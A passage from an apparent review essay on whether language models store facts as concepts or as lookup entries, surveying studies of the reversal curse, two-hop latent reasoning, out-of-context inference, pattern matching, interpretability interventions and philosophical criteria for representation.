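To test this, Wang and Sun built a model that predicts the vector of the next entity instead of its name, so that a person has the same vector as subject and as object. The model could reverse facts, but it did worse as it became deeper or as more people shared each name. Adding a memory layer, which gives each name almost its own entry, improved the results greatly. A wider version with ordinary layers improved only slightly, although its name-recognition part had about as many parameters as the one with the memory layer (61.1 million against 61.4 million). Lack of capacity therefore does not explain the failure. Solving the problem required both changes, since a standard transformer with a memory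 layer still failed.

This suggests that transformers can learn relations between concepts if they are first given the concepts. Wang and Sun deliberately supplied them, and they acknowledge that their model relies on the location of each entity's vector being known and on each name referring to exactly one thing.

### Remedies that may add a second entry

The most direct remedy is to train on reversed text as well. Golovneva, Allen-Zhu and colleagues (2024), in *Reverse Training to Nurse the Reversal Curse*, trained models on each text both forwards and backwards while keeping chosen strings, such as names, intact. This greatly improved performance on reversal tasks. But a model trained this way has practised producing the earlier name from the later one, so its success does not show that it inferred the reversed relation from the forward one.

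Training with blanks raises the same doubt. Coda-Forno, Wang and Chaudhry (2026), in *The Illusion of Latent Generalization*, compared two versions of it. In one, a BERT-style model fills in missing words using the text on both sides. In the other, an ordinary left-to-right model reads a sentence with a blank and then the complete sentence. Neither model saw the test facts stated in reverse order during training. The table shows their accuracy on the reversed questions.

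| Test facts | BERT-style model | Left-to-right model with blanks | Either model, if the first name was never blank |
|---|---|---|---|
| Abstract symbols | 100% | 99.5% | 0% |
| Comparisons of nonsense words | 60.2% | 16.7% | 0% |
| Fictional celebrities | 86.4% | 45.0% | 0% |

The last column shows why blanks help. If the sentence is "Daphne Barrington directed A Journey Through Time" and her name is blanked out, the model has to produce the name from the film, which is the reversed question in a different word order. Without this training, the model never answered a reversed question correctly.

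Coda-Forno and colleagues then examined the hidden states from which the models predict the answers. The state for a fact was far from the state for its reverse. Given the difference between the states for two facts, a linear probe also could not tell whether the second fact was the reverse of the first or one of certain other facts. They conclude that the models probably store the two directions as separate entries. However, some distance is expected because the two questions have different answers and the states were measured just before the model answers. The two states could also still be related non-linearly.

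#### Sentences that give nothing away

Ma, Huang and colleagues (2026) made more progress without training on the reversed facts in *Breaking the Reversal Curse in Autoregressive Language Models via Identity Bridge*. They fine-tuned Llama 3.2 1B on 100 made-up couples. Besides facts such as Alice's husband being Bob, the training data included "The wife of Alice's husband is Alice" and "The name of Bob is Bob", neither of which links Alice to Bob. The model could then name Bob's wife about 50% of the time, compared with almost never without the extra sentences.

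They explain the effect with a proof about a one-layer transformer. A simplified version for one couple arranges the model's scores in a grid.

| Possible answer | Question about Alice | Question about Bob |
|---|---|---|
| Alice | 1 | ? |
| Bob | 1 | 1 |

The fact about Alice's husband fixes the score for Bob in the first column, and the extra sentences fix each person's score with themselves. Nothing fixes the remaining score, which determines whether the model can name Bob's wife. But training favours grids with a small nuclear norm, a measure that is low when the rows and columns repeat one another. Here the norm is lowest if the remaining score is also 1. Without the extra sentences, three of the four scores are free, and the norm is lowest if all three are 0.

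The model thus fills in the reverse because training favours a simpler matrix, which may also be why a model forms a geometry in a network with plenty of space. The effect is fragile in a real language model. Accuracy was close to 100% when the names were single-token numbers, but only about 10% for names of three tokens. The effect disappeared when the sentence about Alice was "The name of Alice is Alice". The model also learned a shortcut, sometimes answering that Bob's wife is Bob. The sentence "The wife of Alice's husband is Alice" gives the model practice at naming Alice as somebody's wife, which may be part of why it works.

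### Chains of two facts

A model that has learned that Kevin's favourite author is Ursula and that Ursula was born in Oslo has enough information to infer where Kevin's favourite author was born. If it can write out its reasoning, it can retrieve one fact, write it down and then retrieve the other. Researchers who want to know what the model can infer from its parameters alone therefore require an immediate answer.

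Tests of chained relations also have to rule out shortcuts. In *Do Large Language Models Perform Latent Multi-Hop Reasoning without Exploiting Shortcuts?*, Yang, Kassner and colleagues used questions such as which country hosted the Summer Olympics in the year Scarlett Johansson was born. If a training text mentions both her and the United States, a model might link the two without retrieving the year. The researchers therefore excluded questions whose subject and answer might have appeared together in training.

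*Lessons from Studying Two-Hop Latent Reasoning* (2024) avoids the problem by using invented facts. After fine-tuning, models including Llama 3 8B and GPT-4o could combine two invented facts when they wrote out the steps, but not when they had to answer immediately. They sometimes succeeded at answering immediately when one fact was invented and the other was real, perhaps because the real fact had already appeared in many different combinations in ordinary training text.

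#### Why the second fact is the problem

Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Why Knowing Both Hops Is Not Enough*, investigated this in a small eight-layer transformer. They gave each made-up entity 20 relations to other entities, chosen at random. The model trained on all of these single facts and on chains of two facts. The training chains used only some of the facts, which we can call the practised facts. The test used new chains.

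| First fact | Second fact | Result on new chains |
|---|---|---|
| Practised | Practised | Perfect after long training |
| Unpractised | Practised | Clear improvement later still |
| Practised | Unpractised | Near chance |
| Unpractised | Unpractised | Near chance |

Success therefore depended on the second fact. By the fifth layer, the model had usually identified the chain's middle entity, such as Ursula in the example above. Zhang and colleagues replaced the hidden state for this entity with one from a different fact that led to the same entity. Early in training, this usually made the answer wrong. Later, the model still answered correctly after the replacement, and its accuracy on new chains rose at about the same time. By then, it represented the middle entity in the same way whichever fact led to it, which is a step towards concept-level encoding.

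The upper layers then have to find the second fact. For a single-fact question, however, the lower layers find the answer and the upper layers only turn it into an output. A linear map from layer five to the final layer reproduced this step almost perfectly. An unpractised fact is therefore available in the lower layers but not in the upper ones, so the model in effect has to learn it twice before it can use it in the second step of a chain.

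If this explanation is right, passing the hidden states through the same layers a second time should help. Zhang and colleagues made the top four layers share their parameters with the bottom four, and the model then generalised to all four kinds of chain. Training the upper layers on single facts, given as hidden states, also helped, even with no additional examples of chains.

Their data follow the design of *Grokked Transformers*, a 2024 paper by Boshi Wang and others. Models in that study also failed to generalise beyond the training distribution on chains, but they did generalise on comparisons of two entities' attributes. The layer-by-layer account suggests that this is because a model comparing two people's ages can retrieve both at the same time in its lower layers, leaving only the comparison for the upper layers. It never needs to retrieve a fact in the upper layers. This matters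 for the argument from model size because its clearest examples of relationships too numerous to list are comparisons, not chains.

#### Larger models

Large commercial models can sometimes combine facts without writing out their reasoning. *Recent LLMs can do 2-hop and 3-hop latent no-CoT reasoning*, a post on the forum LessWrong, reports tests on combinations of real facts that seem unlikely to occur together in a text. One question is which element has an atomic number equal to Nikola Tesla's age at death. He died at 86, so the answer is radon. Answering immediately, Google's Gemini 3 Pro got 60% of two-step questions and 34% of three-step questions right. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 got 31% and 7%, and did better than the later Opus 4.5.

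Gemini 3 Pro is very unlikely to have stored the answers to most such questions separately, so its score is good evidence that it combined facts. The score is weaker evidence about the form of those facts, because chained lookups could give the same answers. The failures in small models are not evidence that they lack descriptions of the entities, since the small transformer had a description of the middle entity and still could not take the second step.

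### An unnamed city

Researchers can use a new concept to test whether a model can build a description from scattered facts. Treutlein, Choi and colleagues (2024), in *Connecting the Dots*, fine-tuned GPT-3.5 on the distances and directions between known cities and five places with labels such as City 50337. The labels stood for Paris, São Paulo, Tokyo, New York and Lagos. The training data included about 5,000 examples for each place, with some noise in the distances, and used only known cities at least 2,000 kilometres away. No example named the hidden city or mentioned anything about it except its position.

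Afterwards, the model named the hidden city correctly 56% of the time. It also gave a probability of 57% to the right local food in multiple-choice questions where the wrong options came from neighbouring countries. The prompts contained no distances, and the model did not write out any reasoning. When the researchers instead put up to 200 training examples in the prompt, performance was close to the baseline. The model therefore probably combined the evidence during training rather than when answering the question.

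A lookup table of distances cannot produce the name of a city or its food. But the model already had a description of Paris, and fine-tuning may only have connected the new label to it, making everything the model could say about Paris available. That is still a way of using concepts, and it shows how few facts may be needed once a concept exists. Hiding a place the model had never encountered would be a harder and more informative test. The connection was also imperfect. The model's average error was 283 kilometres for distant cities and larger for cities close to the hidden place, possibly because it had never trained on short distances.

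Another task used 19 simple functions with meaningless names, such as one that adds 14 to a number. The training data showed only their inputs and outputs. When asked to define a function in code, GPT-3.5 gave the correct definition a probability of 43%, compared with 3% when the prompt named a different function. It could also work backwards from an output to a possible input, giving correct answers a probability of 60%, compared with a baseline of 11%.

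This looks like the reversal that GPT-3 could not do for invented celebrities. Treutlein and colleagues think the model succeeded here because these functions are simple rules, not arbitrary links between names, and it already knew how to invert such rules. Once the model has identified a function as "add 14", it can work out the inverse from that description, whereas Daphne Barrington's name can't be worked out from the title of her film.

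The method was unreliable for more complex functions. Performance on combining two learned functions was only 6 percentage points above the baseline, even though the training data included some examples of combining other functions. GPT-4 did better than GPT-3.5 on the four tasks used to test both.

### New words with no history

Shaki, La Malfa and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding the Logical Capabilities of Large Language Models via Out-of-Context Representation Learning*, removed the advantage of existing concepts by adding new tokens to the vocabularies of Llama 3 8B and Mistral 7B. They trained only the embeddings of these tokens, using yes-or-no questions such as whether one new token was smaller than another.

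In the simplest version, Llama was trained only on the fact that each of ten tokens was smaller than the next, and every training answer was "yes". It was then right at least 97% of the time when the question put tokens further apart in the correct order. But it also said "yes" when the question reversed two neighbours, getting only 1% of those right, so it had not learned an order.

A richer version added statements whose answer was "no". The table shows accuracy on pairs in the right order, by the number of steps between the tokens. Guessing would score 50%.

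| Steps apart | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 61% | 55% | 61% | 65% | 65% | 76% | 90% | 90% |
| Mistral 7B | 56% | 58% | 52% | 58% | 65% | 64% | 75% | 94% |

Accuracy rose as tokens got further apart in the order, as it does when people compare numbers. If the models were chaining neighbouring pairs together, accuracy should have fallen, because longer chains should be harder. The rise would be expected if each embedding holds an approximate position, because errors matter less for tokens that are far apart. Shaki and colleagues averaged Llama's embeddings over ten runs and plotted them in two dimensions. The embeddings lay along a curve in their correct order, much like Llama's embeddings for ordinary numbers. For equality, where there are no positions to compare, Llama's accuracy fell from 57% to 45% as chains became longer.

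The rising accuracy is less impressive than it looks, because the models may only have needed to reverse some of the added statements, such as that a later token is not smaller than an earlier one. Also, because everything else is fixed, the facts have to be stored in the embeddings, much as they are in Paccanaro and Hinton's system of vectors and matrices. The experiment therefore shows that a pretrained model can read an order from suitable vectors, but not that ordinary training, which can change all the parameters, would produce such vectors.

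That difference may explain some of the disagreement about reversal. Llama was right about 75% of reversed equalities in the simplest version, against a baseline of 50%. Shaki and colleagues take this as a sign that the reversal failure is linguistic. Han and McClelland's models, in which training could also change other parameters, were at chance on reversed comparisons despite equally clear wording. The two experiments differ in other ways, but a model that can store eight answers in other parameters depends less on placing each chess player in an order. Mistral also did no better than chance on reversed equalities in the richer version.

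### Relationships stated in the prompt

Models do much better when the prompt states the relationships. In *Cognitive Maps in Large Language Models*, Qin, Cohen and Reddy (2026) tested 11 models with about 600 million to 70 billion parameters. Each prompt gave two relationships between three entities, such as "Alice has daughter Beth" and "Beth has daughter Carol", and asked about one it did not state. The tests covered 14 settings, including family trees, age comparisons and networks of biological interactions.

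In most settings, models with more than about 10 billion parameters answered reliably, even when random three-letter strings replaced the names. The training text cannot have contained information about the grandmother of such a string, so the models must have computed the answers.

Smaller models do poorly on this kind of task. A November 2026 instalment of the series that Allen-Zhu and Li began reports tests on models with up to 8 billion parameters, trained on up to a trillion tokens. The prompt gave the birth years of three people and stated that three others were each born in the same year as one of them. When asked for the birth year of one of the second three, most models had an accuracy near the 33.3% expected from guessing. Only the largest transformers reached about 50%, and adding 500 tokens of unrelated text removed most of that advantage. When the prompt stated the birth year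 directly, every model scored at least 99.1%.

#### Links or positions

To find out how the larger models represent the relationships, Qin and colleagues replaced the hidden state for "Beth" in the prompt about Alice, Beth and Carol with the state for "Eve" from a prompt in which Daisy is Eve's mother and Eve is Fiona's. If Eve's state had contained the attribute "has mother Daisy", the model should have named Daisy as Eve's mother. It named Alice instead, and treated Carol as Eve's daughter. The state evidently combined a name with a role in the family, and the role did not depend on the name.

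Names and roles also turned out to be roughly additive:

state(name, role) ≈ vector for the name + vector for the role

Qin and colleagues estimated the difference between two roles from one name. When they added this difference to the state of one person in another family and subtracted it from the state of a second person, the model behaved as if the two people had swapped roles.

A further experiment tested whether the model gives each entity a position in an overall map, as in geometric memory. In the first prompt Alice's daughter was Beth, and in the second Alice's mother was Beth. In both, Beth's daughter was Carol. The researchers moved the model's states for the statement about Carol from the second prompt into the first. If Carol's state had recorded her position relative to Alice, the model should have treated her as Alice's sister. It mostly treated her as Alice's granddaughter,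 which means it had stored two separate links and joined them when asked. In some cases, mainly in family trees, its answers shifted towards the answer for the second prompt.

The links can contradict each other. Qin and colleagues changed a few of the stored vectors that connect roles to names, and the resulting model output that Alice's daughter was Beth but that Beth's mother was Daisy.

#### Why this does not settle how parameters store facts

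Because the names are random, the model cannot have stored answers about the entities, but it can still use what it learned about the relations. It has encountered many families in training, and its parameters contain the rule that a mother's mother is a grandmother. The prompt states both links, so the model only has to apply the rule. A model that has to answer from its parameters must first retrieve those links, and the experiments on reversal and two-step chains show that it may fail to do so even if it can reason well about the same facts in a prompt.

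Models may also store facts from a prompt in a different form from facts learned in training. Qin and colleagues rejected the idea that a model marks Beth with the attribute "has mother Alice" when it reads about her. They had taken that idea from earlier evidence that models seem to attach facts learned in training to the subject as attributes. Finding separate links in the prompt therefore does not show that the parameters hold separate links.

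## What success and failure on the test show

When a model supplies a relationship that its training data left out, it is tempting to conclude that it encodes concepts. That conclusion takes four steps:

1. The right answer did not come from a leaked fact, a common answer or some other surface cue.
2. The model therefore had no stored entry to retrieve, and worked the answer out from other things it had stored.
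3. Those other things include a description of each item in the question.
4. The model used these descriptions when it answered.

Careful controls can establish the first step, and the second then follows almost by definition. AI systems solved several open mathematical problems in 2026, so models can give answers that no training text contained, but a proof does not show how a model stores relations. The third step has the same weakness as premise 4 of the argument from model size, since a model can also produce new answers by using categories and chaining facts. The fourth step needs interventions, because the test score does not depend on how the model reached its answers.

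### Passing by substitution

A learner can answer many new questions just by noticing which phrases are interchangeable. Suppose a training text mentions a firm only as "Anna's employer" and "Ben's landlord". Under both descriptions, readers learn that the firm is based in Leeds and that its founder was called Ruth, but they learn that it makes paint only under the description "Anna's employer". Because the two phrases have always led to the same answers, a learner can swap one for the other and conclude that Ben's landlord makes paint.

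Chang, Park and colleagues (2026) call this pattern matching and define it exactly in *Characterizing Pattern Matching and Its Limits on Compositional Task Structures*. Two fragments are functionally equivalent if they share at least *k* contexts in the training data and give the same result in every context they share. In the example, *k* is 2. The coverage of a dataset is everything a learner can reach from the training examples through a chain of swaps between functionally equivalent fragments. A learner that relies only on these swaps has no basis for an answer outside the coverage.

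Their main test has the same form as the example. Each input consists of three tokens, and the answer is

*t* = *f*₂(*f*₁(*x*₁, *x*₂), *x*₃)

Here *x*₁ could be Anna, *x*₂ "employer" and *x*₃ "product", so that *f*₁ finds the firm and *f*₂ finds what it makes. The training data include the three tokens and the final answer, but never the firm. Both functions are random tables, so the two-step structure is the only regularity to discover. With a vocabulary of 50 tokens, each table has 2,500 entries. The training examples used 70% of each table, or 1,750 entries, which combine into about 61,000 possible inputs.

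Once the training set reached about 20,000 of these inputs, a small GPT-2-style model went quite suddenly from failing on new ones to answering them almost perfectly. Its success on some 40,000 held-out combinations is less impressive than it looks, because two tables with 1,750 entries each are enough to produce all the answers, provided the model learns which first steps give the same intermediate result.

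With 10,000 training examples, swaps could in principle produce every new combination of familiar entries, but the model also learned combinations much faster when more shared contexts supported the swaps. On questions that needed an unfamiliar entry, it stayed at chance (1 in 50) through 50,000 passes over the data.

Chang and colleagues prove that, for a vocabulary of *n* tokens, the number of examples a swapping learner needs grows roughly as

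*n*^(2.5 − 0.5/*k*)

The exponent is 2 if one shared context is enough, 2.25 if the learner needs two, and close to 2.5 if it needs many. The measured exponent was 2.26 for the main model and between 2.13 and 2.28 for models with 68 million to 1.5 billion parameters. Since the number of possible inputs grows as *n*³, the share that training has to cover shrinks as the vocabulary grows, and a model can answer more of the test by substitution. At the measured rate, going from 50 to 500 tokens would multiply the required examples by about 180 and the possible inputs by 1,000.

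The same strategy would do well on the imaginary island. Two towns next to each other in the north–south order are either both north or both south of any other town, so a learner could treat them as interchangeable. For most of the 80 held-out pairs, the training text compares a neighbour of one town with the other town, and the learner can reuse that answer. The evidence would conflict mainly for towns that are very close together. The strategy would even work for many of the 20 pairs from the same province, where a model with only province labels has to guess.

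Swapping fails when part of a question affects the answer in two ways. Suppose Anna in 2010 and Ben in 2020 worked for the same firm, and the question is who ran the firm at the time. The year determines both the firm and the person in charge, so "Anna in 2010" and "Ben in 2020" are not interchangeable. On a task like this, the model did not fully generalise even with 50,000 of the roughly 61,000 possible inputs, and enlarging it to 1.5 billion parameters made little difference. It reached 96% on held-out inputs after 36,000 passes over the data. In terms of the example, its hidden states were still grouped by firm and year together, with almost no sign of a common state for the firm, so a model can score highly on held-out questions without a unified representation of the firm.

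### Interchangeability and concepts

A defender of the inference can reply that having a concept amounts to learning which phrases are interchangeable across enough contexts. The hidden states in the simpler two-step task give this reply some support. Chang and colleagues compared the vectors for different pairs of first tokens using cosine similarity, which is 1 when two vectors point the same way. At the layer and position where the effect was strongest, average similarity was 0.50 higher among pairs that led to the same middle item than among other pairs when more than three shared contexts supported the swap. The difference was 0.28 when there were fewer than three, and zero outside the coverage. Interventions indicated that the model used these groupings. In effect, it had formed a representation of a firm that no training example named.

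Beckmann and Queloz (2025), in *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models*, point to a long philosophical tradition in which grasping a concept mainly means mastering its connections to other concepts. On that view, a learner that treats "Anna's employer" and "Ben's landlord" alike in every context has nothing left to learn about the fact that they are the same firm.

The reply is convincing for recognising one thing under several descriptions, but concept-level encoding is supposed to do more. The shared vector makes each stored fact about the firm available under every description of it. It cannot supply a fact missing from the training data, and nothing could if the tables are random. Sizes and positions are more useful because they determine the answer to a comparison even when no interchangeable case exists.

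Chang and colleagues accept that ordinary language offers other ways to reach new answers. A model might reuse one operation at several steps, or learn a property of a relation that holds for all inputs, such as the fact that "north of" becomes "south of" when the names change places. A learner that only swaps fragments cannot use that property, and Chang and colleagues offer this limit as an explanation of the reversal failure.

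### Failing with the fact in storage

A missed reversal shows that a model cannot get from one name to another in a particular direction, but the link between them may still be in its parameters. For example, GPT-4's early layers may add Tom Cruise's mother's name to the hidden state for his name, but not add his name to the hidden state for hers. The model would then be unable to use the stored link to answer a question that gives only her name.

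*Rote Learning Considered Useful* (Wu, Das and colleagues, 2025) shows that a model can store many facts that it doesn't recall when asked ordinary questions. The researchers had GPT-4 invent 100 pairs for each of five relations, such as people and their mothers, and trained a small model, Qwen2.5-1.5B, on each pair with a meaningless token between the two names. After 20 passes, the model gave the right name a high probability only when the prompt included that exact token.

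Next, the researchers fine-tuned the model for one pass on 50 of the pairs, now worded as a question such as "Who is Gene Finley's mother?" For the other 50 pairs, the average probability of the right answer to the same question rose from 18% to 79%. For the relation between works and their authors, eight passes on just one pair and one question were enough for the model to answer that question correctly for all the remaining pairs. It answered reworded versions correctly about three quarters of the time. After training with English questions, it could also answer in German, Spanish, Chinese and Japanese. Unrelated questions seldom produced the memorised names, so the model was not simply repeating them whenever the subject appeared.

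Testing the model with ordinary questions after the first stage would have suggested that it had not learned who most of these people's mothers were. The second stage gave it no information about the other 50 people, so the names must already have been in its parameters. Thorough memorisation even improved the results. When Wu and colleagues stopped the first stage after three passes, with 48% of the author pairs memorised, the model got 38% right after the second stage. When the first stage ran for 20 passes, it got 100% right.

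The questions ran in the same direction as the memorised pairs, so the experiment does not test reversal. A researcher who did not know about the first stage might also take the model's success in answering questions about 50 unpractised people as evidence of concept-level encoding, when the model had memorised every pair.

Similar gaps occur between languages. In *Bridging the Language Gap*, Sun, Huang and colleagues describe models that answer a chained factual question correctly in English but fail on the same question in another language. Such a model evidently has the facts, so it must be failing to retrieve or combine them.

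### Swapping parts of a question inside a model

Unlike test scores, interventions can provide evidence about whether a model uses the concepts it encodes. *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee et al., 2025) examined how Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku completes a sentence asking for the opposite of "small" in English, French and Chinese.

Individual neurons in a language model usually take part in many unrelated tasks, so the researchers trained a substitute for Claude's MLP blocks, made up of 30 million features. Each feature is active on few inputs, and many have a recognisable meaning. For each sentence, the researchers traced which features influenced one another and the answer, discarded weak influences and grouped the remaining features by meaning. The resulting diagram is a hypothesis about Claude. They tested it by suppressing some groups of features in Claude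 itself, adding others and recording the output.

The diagrams contained separate groups for the operation ("opposite"), the word it applies to ("small") and the language. Of 27 features in the groups that seemed to be multilingual, 20 were active in all three versions of the sentence. Three interventions changed the groups one at a time:

- Replacing the features for "opposite" with features for "synonym", taken from an English sentence, made Claude give a synonym of "small" in the language of each prompt.
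- Replacing the features for "small" with English-derived features for "hot" made it give the opposite of "hot" in each language.
- Replacing the language features changed the language of the answer but kept its meaning.

This is stronger evidence than a test score. Claude has a representation of "opposite" that works with different adjectives, and a representation of "small" that works with different operations. The property-based decoders showed no such separation, because many returned the same property whichever relation researchers fitted them to.

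The swaps were somewhat artificial, because the synonym features had to be six times as active as in an ordinary sentence, though the swap began to work at about four times. Lindsey and colleagues also chose examples where their method succeeded, and they estimate that it gives satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried. More importantly, the method takes the model's attention patterns as given, and the step from "opposite" to "large" seems to run through attention. The experiment therefore reveals least about the stored relationship between "small" and "large". Training text in all three languages surely paired those words, so Claude could have a single lookup entry shared by the three languages.

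In another example from Lindsey and colleagues, Claude adds 36 and 59 using a feature for adding a number that ends in 6 to one that ends in 9, which leads to an answer ending in 5. They call this a lookup table, like the single-digit sums that children memorise. But the same feature was active when Claude predicted the year in a citation of volume 36 of *Polymer*, a journal founded in 1960. Adding 36 to 1959 gives the right year, 1995. When the researchers replaced the feature with one for adding two numbers that end in 9, the prediction changed to 1998. A small memorised table can thus help to answer many new questions, including some that do not look like arithmetic.

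A single answer can also come from both memory and computation. Claude correctly names Austin as the capital of the state containing Dallas. Replacing its features for Texas with features for California changed the answer to Sacramento, but Claude also had a direct path from Dallas to Austin that bypassed Texas.

#### Later work on shared features

Harrasse, Draye and colleagues (2025), in *Tracing Multilingual Representations in LLMs with Cross-Layer Transcoders*, used the same kind of substitute on models they had trained themselves. The main models had 12 layers and about 178 million parameters, and learned from text in English, German, French, Arabic and Chinese. Features in the middle layers tended to respond to several languages, while those in the early and late layers were more language-specific, whether English made up 20% or 90% of the text. A model trained without any English showed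 the same pattern, so English is not needed as a common language. Models with only four layers did not show this pattern.

They could also make a model switch languages by changing a few features in its final layers, but early features like those Lindsey and colleagues had used to change the language appeared only in some contexts, such as after an opening quotation mark. Where the models succeeded in English but failed in another language, Harrasse and colleagues found weak features in the late layers and weak groupings in the middle ones. Arabic words were often split into small fragments, and the first layers were taken up with reassembling them. A wrong answer in Arabic may therefore reflect trouble reading or writing the words rather than the lack of a shared concept.

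Two other studies are consistent with this. *The Same but Different* reports evidence that models use the same circuit for grammatical processes that English and Chinese share. *How Do Language Models Speak Languages?* distinguishes a process that maintains the target language from one that represents meaning.

### Philosophical criteria

Marcus's diagnosis of the reversal failure drew on what Fodor and Pylyshyn called systematicity. They held that anyone who can think "John loves Mary" can also think "Mary loves John", because the two mental representations have the same parts. They would accept a system whose representations have such parts and whose processes respond to how those parts are arranged. Success after training on enough examples would not satisfy them, because they wanted an explanation of why someone who can think one of these thoughts could hardly be unable to think the other.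 *The Coverage Principle* (2025), an earlier version of Chang and colleagues' paper, presents coverage as a formal account of when the pattern matching that Fodor and Pylyshyn criticised can succeed.

Their criterion concerns what a system can represent, not what it knows. A person can understand the sentence "Mary Lee Pfeiffer's son is Tom Cruise" without knowing whether it is true, so a missed reversal is not in itself a failure of systematicity. Conversely, a database of triples has representations with reusable parts but may store every fact separately.

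Budding (2025), in *What Do Large Language Models Know?*, applies a less demanding standard, which the philosopher Martin Davies proposed in 1990. Under this standard, a system has tacit knowledge of a rule if its inputs and outputs have meanings, a single internal mechanism (a causal common factor) is responsible for all the answers that follow the rule, and the relevant inputs share some property that engages this mechanism. Budding relaxes the last condition for language models, so that the inputs need only have similar vectors.

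A network that had memorised each question with its answer would not qualify. Researchers can check for this by intervening on the network, since changing a common factor should alter all the related answers, while changing one memorised pair should alter only one. Budding's main evidence is a 2022 study by Kevin Meng and others, who edited an MLP block so that the model placed the Eiffel Tower in another city. The edited model gave the new location even when prompts were worded differently, and most unrelated answers stayed the same. Budding calls this evidence preliminary, partly because later researchers found that editing other parts of the network worked about as well.

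Such evidence shows different things about storage depending on the rule. A single lookup entry, (Eiffel Tower, located in, Paris), could be the common factor behind every wording of a fact, and the model would then have tacit knowledge of that fact. The evidence supports concept-level encoding only if the common factor lies behind many different relationships. On the island, for instance, changing Arlen's stored position should change its comparison with every town it has moved past, and no others.

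Yetman (2025), in *Representation in large language models*, asks directly whether models work from representations or from lookup tables. He gives four conditions that together are sufficient for a system to represent some feature of the world or of its input:

- An internal state carries information about the feature.
- The system is able to exploit that information.
- Doing so enables behaviour related to the feature that survives small changes in conditions.
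- The internal state plays a causal role in that behaviour.

Test results alone cannot establish all of these, and Yetman concludes that there is "no such thing as a diagnostic behavior". A driver who reaches a school by an unfamiliar route may have a map or may have tried every road. If she fails, she may still have a map but have run into roadworks.

His best example is Othello-GPT, a small model trained to continue lists of moves in the board game Othello. Even when its training data omitted a quarter of the possible continuations, 99.98% of its moves were legal. Researchers could read the contents of each square from the model's hidden states. When they edited those hidden states to change a piece's owner, the model's predicted moves changed to fit the altered board. This meets all four conditions, but the model constructs the board from the moves in the prompt, so the result is only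 weak evidence about how parameters store facts.

Yetman's conditions also apply to one feature at a time. A model that stored only each town's province could meet them for provinces, which would establish property-level encoding. It would also have to meet them for positions to be credited with the full order of the towns.

Beckmann and Queloz distinguish three kinds of understanding. A model has *conceptual understanding* if one internal feature unifies the many ways a thing can appear. Their example is a feature in Claude 3 Sonnet that responds to the Golden Gate Bridge, both in images and in descriptions in several languages. When Anthropic's researchers amplified this feature, the model brought up the bridge in conversations about other subjects. *State-of-the-world understanding* links such features to represent facts, for example by connecting the bridge to San Francisco. *Principled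 understanding* replaces a collection of memorised facts with a procedure that generates them.

A small transformer learned addition on a cycle of 113 numbers, where 55 + 71 = 13. It first memorised its training examples and failed on sums it had not seen. After about 10,000 passes over the data, it began to answer those correctly too. Its parameters showed that it represented numbers as angles on circles and added them by rotation, much as Paccanaro and Hinton's system did with the numbers 0 to 9. Weight decay then removed the memorised answers.

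Only principled understanding requires that a model can derive new relationships from what it has stored. A model could have well-formed concepts of the bridge and of San Francisco and still have memorised the connection between them. Evidence that a model has a concept of each thing therefore doesn't show that it can work out how they are related.

Beckmann and Queloz add that large models rarely rely on a single mechanism. When Claude completes "Michael Jordan plays the sport of", for example, one pathway promotes sports in general while another promotes basketball. They suggest that humans need compact explanations because our working memory is limited, whereas a language model can hold thousands of crude, overlapping rules. If they are right, this counts against the argument from model size, according to which a shortage of space pushes models towards the most compact encoding.
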